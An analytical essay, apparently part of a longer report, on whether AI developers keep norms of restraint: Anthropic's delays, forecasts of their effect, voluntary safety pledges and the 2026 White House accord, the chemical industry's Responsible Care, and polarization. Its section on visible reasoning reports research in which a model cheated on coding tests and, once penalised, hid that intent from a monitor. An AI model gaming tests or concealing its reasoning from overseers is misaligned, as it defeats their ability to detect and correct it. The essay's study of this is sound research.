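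Some press reports confused these measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay in the release of the latest model, but the six weeks applied to training the next one. Such confusion could start the kind of dispute that Ingham describes. If Anthropic improved its classifiers and released a model in December, a reader who remembered a six-week ban on releases might accuse it of breaking its word, while people who had read Amodei's essay would see nothing wrong.

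Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it may grow longer. He described the overall measures as first steps that Anthropic hoped to formalise over time. The company could therefore drop the waiting period after one or two models without breaking a promise. That matters because Anthropic had loosened its safety framework nine months earlier.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with an essay suggesting shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's training delay was its September pause, which came earlier and had a different cause. Constantin noted that, a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had publicly credited self-improvement for the recent leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic had decided to slow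 this kind of research slightly.

### How much time the delays buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the measures. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate but still considers the delay less important than the 14-day wait would be if Anthropic kept it up (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

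The gap between six weeks and three days is not very surprising, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed. Its researchers can spend December designing better training methods and testing them on smaller models. The January run can then use those methods and may produce a better model than the November run would have. Other companies also carry on as before.

A waiting period works differently because it affects the research itself. Lifland projects that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence,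 a still later milestone, by 37 days.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, arrived at a larger figure and was far more scornful. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that Anthropic would lose control of its models after six more generations and that nothing would advance during each wait. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, and now thought that 85 would have been fairer than 50.

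Häggström assumed that nothing advances during a wait, which he meant to be generous to Anthropic. This assumption largely explains why 84 days is so much more than 37. As Gould and Bostock point out, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. As an invented example, suppose a new model lets a laboratory work one and a half times as fast as the old one did. During a 14-day wait, the laboratory would do 14 days' work at the old speed instead of 21. With the new model, it would then make up the missing seven days' work in under five days. Six such waits would delay it by 28 days in total.

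All these estimates depend on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody can yet measure well. Lifland stresses that the results for longer waits are medians of very wide distributions. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's September essay, which argued that even "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. The estimates would have to be very wrong for a delay of a few weeks to become that long. In Gould and Bostock's runs, a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, delays superintelligence by 126 days.

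When Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", he was comparing it with the leads developers have over one another. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that is three months ahead and stands still for six weeks loses half its lead. But Anthropic is not standing still, so the delay sets the company back less, for the same reason that it benefits the public less. If dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, Anthropic has probably lost far less than six weeks of its research lead. It may still lose close to six weeks of sales if its next product comes out that much later.

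### Whether the restraint serves Anthropic

Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the delay, and they rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors evidently did not expect a heavy loss, but one morning's trading is not enough to show that they thought the delay would be profitable, particularly after weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

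Some of what Anthropic is doing with the time would make business sense anyway. If someone stole the weights of its next model, it would lose much of the advantage it had paid for. According to Constantin, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which any large company would want to do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public statement. Independent evaluators from METR and two other organisations may also be able to tell, since they have "employee-like access" at Anthropic.

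The transfer of staff is harder to explain as publicity, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have announced the delay and left these people where they were. In recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, where they are to stay indefinitely. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan.

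A norm may still have influenced Anthropic if it feared disapproval, and it did have critics. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. A few days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and on the first day of trading more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. These critics expected restraint and reacted when they saw too little of it. They may not have influenced the decision, however, which Amodei attributed to a higher standard that the company had set itself.

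His critics mostly reject the standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the level of safety the company is aiming for "woefully inadequate". Lifland would prefer that developers pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing the race.

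Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their rivals do. They also disagree about the danger, since Amodei does not think Anthropic is on such a course.

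Another comment on StanislavKrym's post quantifies Amodei's side of the argument. If the chance of success is about 80 percent when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and only 60 percent when another company does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of success. The calculation assumes that nobody else would change course. Häggström is among those who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, in the hope that others would stop too. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance of success to 95 percent, stopping alone would be the better choice as long as it had more than about a 57 percent chance of leading to one. With a lower starting figure for Anthropic, such as 65 percent, the threshold falls to about 14 percent. People who trust Anthropic less than the commenter does can therefore favor stopping even if they think its rivals are much less likely to follow.

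### Leaving visible reasoning untrained

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Several developers try not to reward reasoning that reads well or penalise reasoning that looks dishonest or dangerous, because they want to be able to read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This restraint comes closer to a true unwritten norm than the delays do.

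*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained on programming tasks learned to cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote down its plan to do so, and a second model that read this reasoning caught the cheating far more often than one that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it, so the second model could no longer catch it reliably.

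In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations, including Korbak and Balesni, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning is a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They asked developers to measure how well others can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy models. They warned that training directly on the reasoning could make it less informative, but did not propose banning the practice outright.

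OpenAI had stated the principle in September 2024, when it released its first reasoning model, o1. It said that it could not train the model's reasoning to comply with its policies or please users if it wanted to use that reasoning for monitoring. It said it was hiding the raw reasoning from customers partly because untrained reasoning might be unpleasant to read and partly for competitive advantage. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did train the reasoning of its R1 model, released in January 2025, to suit readers, though its purpose was harmless. R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one, even though this slightly lowered its performance.

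In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a more serious departure in the documents it published with Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given the code that assigned rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a result, the models may have learned to write whatever reasoning earned a better score. Safety researchers outside the company criticised its processes.

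These reactions suggest that a norm exists by Whittington's test, which is whether people would blame someone for abandoning a restraint. Anthropic presented the matter as an error that needed explaining, and others blamed the company although no law forbade what had happened. But they knew only because Anthropic had told them. A rival that trained on its models' reasoning and kept quiet would get models whose reasoning looked cleaner, and people might take this as evidence of better behaviour.

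The norm's limits are also unclear. A developer that trains only on final answers may still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues noted that developers might also adopt designs in which models reason in internal numbers instead of words. These models would no longer produce visible reasoning, so their developers would comply with a rule against training on it.

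## Public pledges and how far companies keep them

The AI industry's collective pledges cover testing, security and disclosure, but none covers the training of visible reasoning, so Anthropic's critics had no signed promise to hold the company to. Groups of companies made these pledges at the White House in July 2023, at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and at the White House again in September 2026. A pledge lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did, if they can find out what it did.

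Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judges accountability by three conditions taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens: people can observe what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost compares six arrangements, including American rules for medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, and considers the voluntary commitments of AI companies the weakest in design. Rost also considers these commitments the mechanism that governs the most capable models in practice.

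### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments, in July 2023. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

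The companies made eight promises. They would test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, partly by using outside testers, and share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would protect the weights of unreleased models and reward people who reported flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society such as bias, and support work on problems like climate change and cancer.

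The first seven companies made these commitments only for models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that stayed behind that frontier could have kept releasing models without the commitments ever applying. For the September group, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept the commitments, and breaking them carried no penalty of its own. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that misled its customers about what it was doing. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. At the same time, the Biden administration announced that it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation,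 according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). President Biden signed the order in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reviewed the companies' pledges after the first year. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, they had promised to reward people for finding flaws, but OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, and those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought even these schemes arguably complied because the wording of the commitment was so vague.

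Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mention this ability. Meta said it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying. OpenAI did test GPT-4o before releasing it in May 2024, but the Washington Post reported that the company had rushed its testing through in a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

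### Scoring sixteen companies

The fullest check on the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each in the commitments' own words, and judged each of the 16 companies on every indicator. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model.

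A company scored one point if it had published enough to show that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They searched company blogs, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed.

The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks, so it was possible to keep and document most of them.

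The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. This commitment had three indicators, covering cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on which employees can access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero on all three. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned about eight of the 48 points available across all the companies.

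The eleven companies may have guarded their models despite the low score. Describing defences in detail may help a thief, and a company has good commercial reasons to protect an expensive model whether or not it has promised to. Some of the eleven also do little model development, so the commitment hardly suited them. But stolen weights are as hard to take back as published ones, and most companies' own publications did not show whether they had kept this promise.

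Earlier signatories tended to score higher. The top six, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all signed in July 2023, and each scored at least 60 percent. They are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of advanced models. The gap may have little to do with how seriously each company took its promise. By the end of 2024 the July group had had about 17 months to act on the commitments, while Apple had had only five. The White House also wrote the commitments with the July group in mind, and companies like Salesforce and Palantir are in a different business.

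Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may comply without saying so. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company that runs an excellent insider-threat programme but keeps quiet about it would score zero, while one that posts a page about a programme it set up years before the pledge would get a point. A company could also get a point for a programme that exists mainly on paper. The total score is just as hard to interpret, because supporting AI education counts as much as limiting access to model weights.

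The study therefore measures how much companies disclose, which is only part of keeping a promise. Wang and colleagues want future pledges to specify what evidence would show that they had been kept, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment. These reports could also help show what a company would have done without the pledge.

### The Seoul commitments

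Of the three pledges, only the Frontier AI Safety Commitments include a promise of restraint. Twenty companies made these commitments at the Seoul summit or later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. The signatories included three Chinese developers, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, while both White House pledges involved mainly or only American companies.

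Each company applies its own thresholds. The companies promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets of disproportionate value. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge but appointed no inspector to enforce it, and it specifies no penalty. Governments could still have asked companies awkward questions at the next summit, in Paris, but the hosts gave safety a smaller place on the agenda than before.

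METR counted twelve frameworks by March 2025, so eight of the twenty companies had missed the deadline, including IBM, Samsung, the French developer Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. xAI promised to revise its draft within three months but did not produce a new version until August.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed the twelve frameworks in late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the companies got between 8 and 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent. The Seoul commitments do not require these standards, so a low score is not a breach, but it does mean that a company could meet the deadline with a rather thin document.

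Companies also released models without the safety reports people had come to expect. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report (called a model card) for about three weeks. Google said this was because the release was "experimental", but by then anyone could use the model in its free app. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

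OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without any safety report, and this time employees of OpenAI and Anthropic complained in public. xAI published a model card in August, but outsiders cannot tell whether the criticism prompted it.

None of these releases clearly broke the Seoul commitments, which require openness but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The 2023 commitments do promise reports on significant new models, but they set no deadline either. A critic can reasonably think that a safety report is of little use once millions of people have the model, and Google can reasonably answer that it published one. Ingham worries about disputed acts like these.

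### The accord of September 2026

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both earlier pledges, did not sign.

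The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The commitment starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". These controls are the first of four layers. An internal team must check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator must assess them independently, and a committee of independent board members must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

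The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company decided to search for unauthorised activity by its models once a week, an auditor could truthfully confirm that it did so, even if a model could do serious damage in an afternoon. Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, reports that the signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", so auditors may in time have a common standard to apply, though the signatories would still be the ones writing it.

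None of the four layers requires a company to withhold a model or train the next one more slowly, although the heads of several of the same companies had endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace less than three weeks earlier. Audits could still give companies the reassurance about rivals that an assurance game requires, but under the accord the auditor reports its findings to the board, and rivals would learn of them only if the company published them.

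Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", Rugaber and colleagues report. The announcement included no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agreement relies on outside auditors, but Trump told reporters that the models were so complex that it was very hard for anyone to examine them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act on a broken promise to consumers.

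The signatories said they were committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies" by a future law. At the time, Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

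On December 3 the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, a weaker promise than the others. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

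These promises are easier to check than most of those from 2023. In January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. Meeting the deadlines will not reveal much about a company's willingness to make sacrifices, however. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before, and hiring an auditor costs very little compared with delaying a model. A company's response will be more revealing when an auditor finds a fault in the controls just before a launch. Under the accord, only the company's own board can then require it to act.

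### Responsible Care

The chemical industry made a similar attempt to regulate itself decades ago, and researchers have measured the results much better. After a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, American chemical companies feared stricter laws and the loss of public trust. In the late 1980s their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice that covered areas such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to people who lived near their plants. They reported their own progress to the association, which in the programme's first years required no outside inspection and expelled nobody for failing to comply.

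King and Lenox examined the programme's effect on pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They had an advantage over anyone studying AI pledges, because federal law required chemical plants to report their releases of listed toxic substances whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. This let them compare several thousand plants from 1987 to 1996, allowing for each plant's size, its line of business and the toxicity of its releases.

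Companies that polluted more than was normal for their line of business were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members' plants improved more slowly than non-members' plants. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties. In a later study that compared closely matched plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership made toxic pollution about 16 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

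A promise to pollute less could go with slower improvement, possibly because members of a programme share a reputation but pay for their own improvements. If one of ten members spends $10 million on a filter that brings each of the ten $3 million in public goodwill, the group gains $30 million, but the company that bought the filter gets back only $3 million. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by letting the others buy filters. Membership may even protect a heavy polluter from the criticism that would otherwise have pushed it to act.

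The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership reduced accidents at plants by roughly two thirds. Companies seem to have used the programme's advice where ignoring it would have hurt them. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, destroy its equipment and bring it bad publicity, whereas a small increase in solvent emissions may go unnoticed.

If AI companies behave similarly, they will probably keep the promises that protect them from visible disasters of their own, such as one of their models breaking into another company's computers. They have less reason to keep promises that mostly benefit others, such as sharing information about risks with a competitor or waiting while everyone else fixes their software.

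The comparison may be too pessimistic about AI, because Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, most of them unknown to the public, while the accord has six signatories, all famous. When Grok 4 appeared without a safety report, critics blamed xAI rather than the whole AI industry, so the company could not hide behind a shared reputation as a minor chemical manufacturer could. But the small number also makes the effect of a pledge harder to measure. King and Lenox could compare members with many companies outside the programme, whereas nearly every leading American AI developer has signed some pledge.

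## Polarization: when rivals come to be seen as threats

The chemical companies that neglected Responsible Care did so because each wanted others to pay for the filters, not because they feared one another. Restraint can also fail out of fear, as Levitsky and Ziblatt argue it does in democracies. When a society divides into camps with incompatible views of the world, each camp comes to see the other as a danger. Losing then looks like a catastrophe, so politicians who would normally accept defeat use every lawful power to prevent it, which convinces the other camp that its fear was justified.

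In Chile, the whole sequence took about three years. The socialist Salvador Allende came first in the 1970 presidential election with 36 percent of the vote, which left the final choice to congress. By custom congress chose the leading candidate, but conservatives feared a second Cuba and tried to install the runner-up, which the constitution allowed. The attempt failed, and Allende took office without a majority in congress. He then used legal loopholes to carry out his programme. His opponents revived a rarely used power to remove ministers and forced out the interior minister, whom Allende promptly made defence minister. By 1973 each side was calling the other fascist or totalitarian. That September the army seized power and ruled for 17 years.

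The sequence can stop at several points. Levitsky and Ziblatt note that Western European parties have often kept to democratic norms despite wide ideological differences. They think the danger is greatest when members of the two camps rarely meet. Even a frightened party may accept defeat. According to *Tyranny of the Minority* (Levitsky and Ziblatt 2024), this is easier when the party believes that it has a reasonable chance of winning again and that defeat will not take away its supporters' lives, livelihoods or most cherished principles.

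The United States came close to a breakdown in 1801. The governing Federalists suspected Thomas Jefferson's party of treasonous sympathy for revolutionary France. When a flaw in the electoral system sent the presidential election to the House of Representatives, some Federalists proposed using their majority there to keep Jefferson out. They never carried out these plans, but news of them led the governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia to mobilise their militias. The Federalists gave way partly because private negotiations seem to have persuaded their leaders that Jefferson would spare the navy and the national bank. Many also expected to return to office soon, although the party never won the presidency again.

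### The Garland seat

The term "constitutional hardball" comes from the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, whose *Constitutional Hardball* (2004) gives it three characteristics. The conduct is defensible under standard constitutional doctrine, though sometimes only barely. It breaks with settled understandings that underlie the written rules. The stakes are extremely high, because the players are fighting for control of the national government.

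The Senate's refusal to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, Ingham's main example, is also the standard recent case of hardball. Justice Antonin Scalia died on February 13, 2016, and by early evening the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, had announced that the next president should fill the seat. Obama nominated Garland in March anyway. According to Levitsky and Ziblatt, the Senate had allowed every president since 1866 to fill a Supreme Court vacancy if he tried to do so before his successor was elected. Fishkin and Pozen (2018), in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, slightly more cautiously call the blockade "arguably unprecedented". They mention an imperfect precursor in 1968, when senators used a filibuster to stop Lyndon Johnson's choice for chief justice.

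After Donald Trump won the election and nominated Neil Gorsuch for the seat, Senate Democrats retaliated with a filibuster. Republicans then changed the Senate's rules so that a simple majority could end debate on a Supreme Court nominee, as Democrats had done in 2013 for most other nominations. In 2020 Republicans confirmed Amy Coney Barrett while people were already voting in the presidential election, although they had said four years earlier that voters should decide first. Levitsky said in The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Completely uncharted territory’* that blocking Garland had seemed unthinkable until it happened, and that Democrats then realised they could do nothing about it.

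The case is good evidence that one use of hardball leads to another, but weaker evidence that fear starts the process. McConnell announced his position a month before there was a nominee, and the nominee was a moderate whom a senior Republican senator had once called a consensus choice. Republicans may have feared a liberal majority on the court. They may also just have seen a chance to gain a seat for decades, which would fit Tushnet's view that hardball occurs when politicians see an opportunity to change the constitutional order permanently. Each motive can strengthen the other. *Trump and the Crisis of Liberal Democracy* argues that polarization has politicised institutions such as the Supreme Court and the FBI, and so raised the stakes of appointments to them.

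A rival's motive affects what might restore restraint. A frightened rival may hold back if it receives credible reassurance, but one that sees a chance to win permanently will take reassurance as a sign that it can safely go ahead.

### One side playing harder

Fishkin and Pozen argue that the two sides in Levitsky and Ziblatt's sequence have not escalated at the same rate in the United States. Since at least the mid-1990s, they say, both parties have played constitutional hardball, but Republicans have done so more often and more intensely. Fishkin (2020), *Narrative Hardball*, describes the pattern as "reciprocal but not symmetrical". Obama, for example, did not try to seat Garland without the Senate's consent, though some commentators urged him to, and he did not use his power to make temporary appointments while the Senate was in recess. Fishkin and Pozen attribute the difference between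 the parties to their donors, voters and ideas. For example, a party that wants a smaller government has less to lose when a budget dispute shuts the government down.

Bernstein (2018), in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, accepts that Republicans have played more hardball over time but doubts they differ so much from Democrats. He thinks Presidents Clinton and Obama are at least as easy to blame for the shutdowns as Congress. He also considers Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran, made despite strong opposition in Congress, an important example of Democratic hardball. There is no neutral way to count such acts, and each side will remember the other's acts better than its own.

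If Fishkin and Pozen are right, one side can remain restrained for decades after the other has largely stopped. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because one aggressive developer need not lead every other developer to abandon restraint at once, but the more restrained party in their account also lost a Supreme Court seat.

### Experiments on hostility and fair play

If polarization weakens restraint, strongly partisan voters should be more willing to forgive undemocratic behaviour by their own side. Graham and Svolik tested this in *Democracy in America?* (2020) by asking roughly 1,700 Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates whose party, policies and background varied at random. Some candidates took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, or ignoring unfavourable court rulings.

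Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost 11.7 percent of their vote share on average. They lost only 3.5 percent in contests that resembled real elections, where the candidates had the policies expected of their parties. Only about 13 percent of respondents were willing to punish a candidate of their own party if it meant voting for the other party, and strong partisans were the least willing. A politician who breaks a democratic norm therefore risks losing few of his own supporters.

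However, the experiment varied the candidates, not voters' feelings about the other party. A loyal Republican may forgive an undemocratic Republican because he hates Democrats, or because he cares a lot about keeping taxes low and the Democrat would raise them. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change how people feel about the other party and see what else changes.

In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not* (2022), Broockman, Kalla and Westwood tested whether reducing affective polarization increases support for democratic norms. Affective polarization is dislike between supporters of different parties, as opposed to disagreement over policy. The researchers changed this dislike in several ways, including a money-sharing game in which a supporter of the other party treated the participant well or badly. People who came to dislike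 the other party less did not become more supportive of democratic norms. They were as willing as before to let their own party's politicians ignore judges appointed by the other party or prosecute journalists. Voelkel and colleagues found a similar result in 2023 using three different methods of reducing hostility. Participants felt warmer toward the other party but remained as willing to vote for undemocratic candidates from their own.

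A larger study, also led by Voelkel, tried 25 short treatments, such as videos and quizzes, on about 32,000 Americans, and nearly all the treatments reduced hostility. According to *Affective polarization, democratic norms, and support for elite transgression* (Kokkonen and Harteveld, 2025), strong reductions in hostility did make people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates in their own party, but no less tolerant of undemocratic acts when asked about them directly. Kokkonen and Harteveld suggest that the treatments in earlier studies may have been too weak. They also think that hostile voters still value democratic norms but believe too much would be lost if the other side won.

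One of the most effective treatments for reducing support for undemocratic acts corrected people's exaggerated beliefs about how undemocratic their opponents were. In *Why Voters Who Value Democracy Participate in Democratic Backsliding* (2023), Braley and colleagues found that people were most willing to break democratic norms if they thought the other party would break them, and that they usually overestimated how willing the other party was. Correcting these overestimates also made people more committed to the norms.

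Together, the experiments support Levitsky and Ziblatt's argument about fear better than their argument about dislike. Rivals can apparently detest each other and still play fair if neither expects the other to cheat. But the evidence is mostly American and concerns voters, whereas Levitsky and Ziblatt write mainly about politicians. The studies also asked about fairly blatant abuses. Kokkonen and Harteveld think hostile voters might be more willing to approve of hardball, which lies in a grey area, but nobody has shown this.

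Polarization is not necessary for backsliding either. Levitsky told The Christian Science Monitor that Hungary was much less ideologically polarized than the United States. Its democracy declined because the opposition had collapsed and left the governing party with far too much power. A side that is that much stronger may abandon restraint even if it doesn't fear the other.

### Accepting a rival's victory in AI

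Mutual toleration between AI developers would mean that each could accept another company building the most powerful models first, even if it disliked that company and kept competing with it. OpenAI's 2018 charter went further. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise applied only to rivals whose values OpenAI judged acceptable.

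Most of the leading companies were started because their founders did not trust a particular rival with powerful AI. In 2015, before they founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, would end up with far too much power. By 2017 OpenAI's other leaders had the same worry about Musk, and wrote to tell him so. Musk left the board in 2018 and later started xAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with its leadership about safety.

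Developers now say similar things about China. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and said it wanted American-led AI to prevail over authoritarian AI. Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development partly for the same reason. These statements also help companies that want government contracts or lighter regulation, so they are imperfect evidence of what the companies believe.

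A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a belief matters. Suppose a developer gives 100 points to building very powerful AI first and safely, and zero to its model causing a disaster. If it races, it has a 60 percent chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of disaster. If it waits for better safeguards, the risk of disaster falls to 5 percent, but its chance of finishing first falls to 40 percent. Racing is worth 54 points plus 40 percent of the value the developer places on a rival's victory, and waiting is worth 38 points plus 60 percent of that value.

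Waiting and racing are equally good choices when the rival's victory is worth 80 points. A developer that puts it at 85, because it thinks the rival is competent and decent, should wait. One that puts it at 40 should race, even though it believes its haste doubles the risk of a disaster. A short delay can make sense even for a developer that distrusts its rival much more. If the same safety work reduced the chance of finishing first only from 60 to 55 percent, waiting would be the better choice as long as the rival's victory was worth more than 35 points. As developers grow more afraid of their rivals, they therefore lose the incentive for long delays well before short ones. A developer that publicly describes its rival as dangerous is also telling that rival not to expect a long delay.

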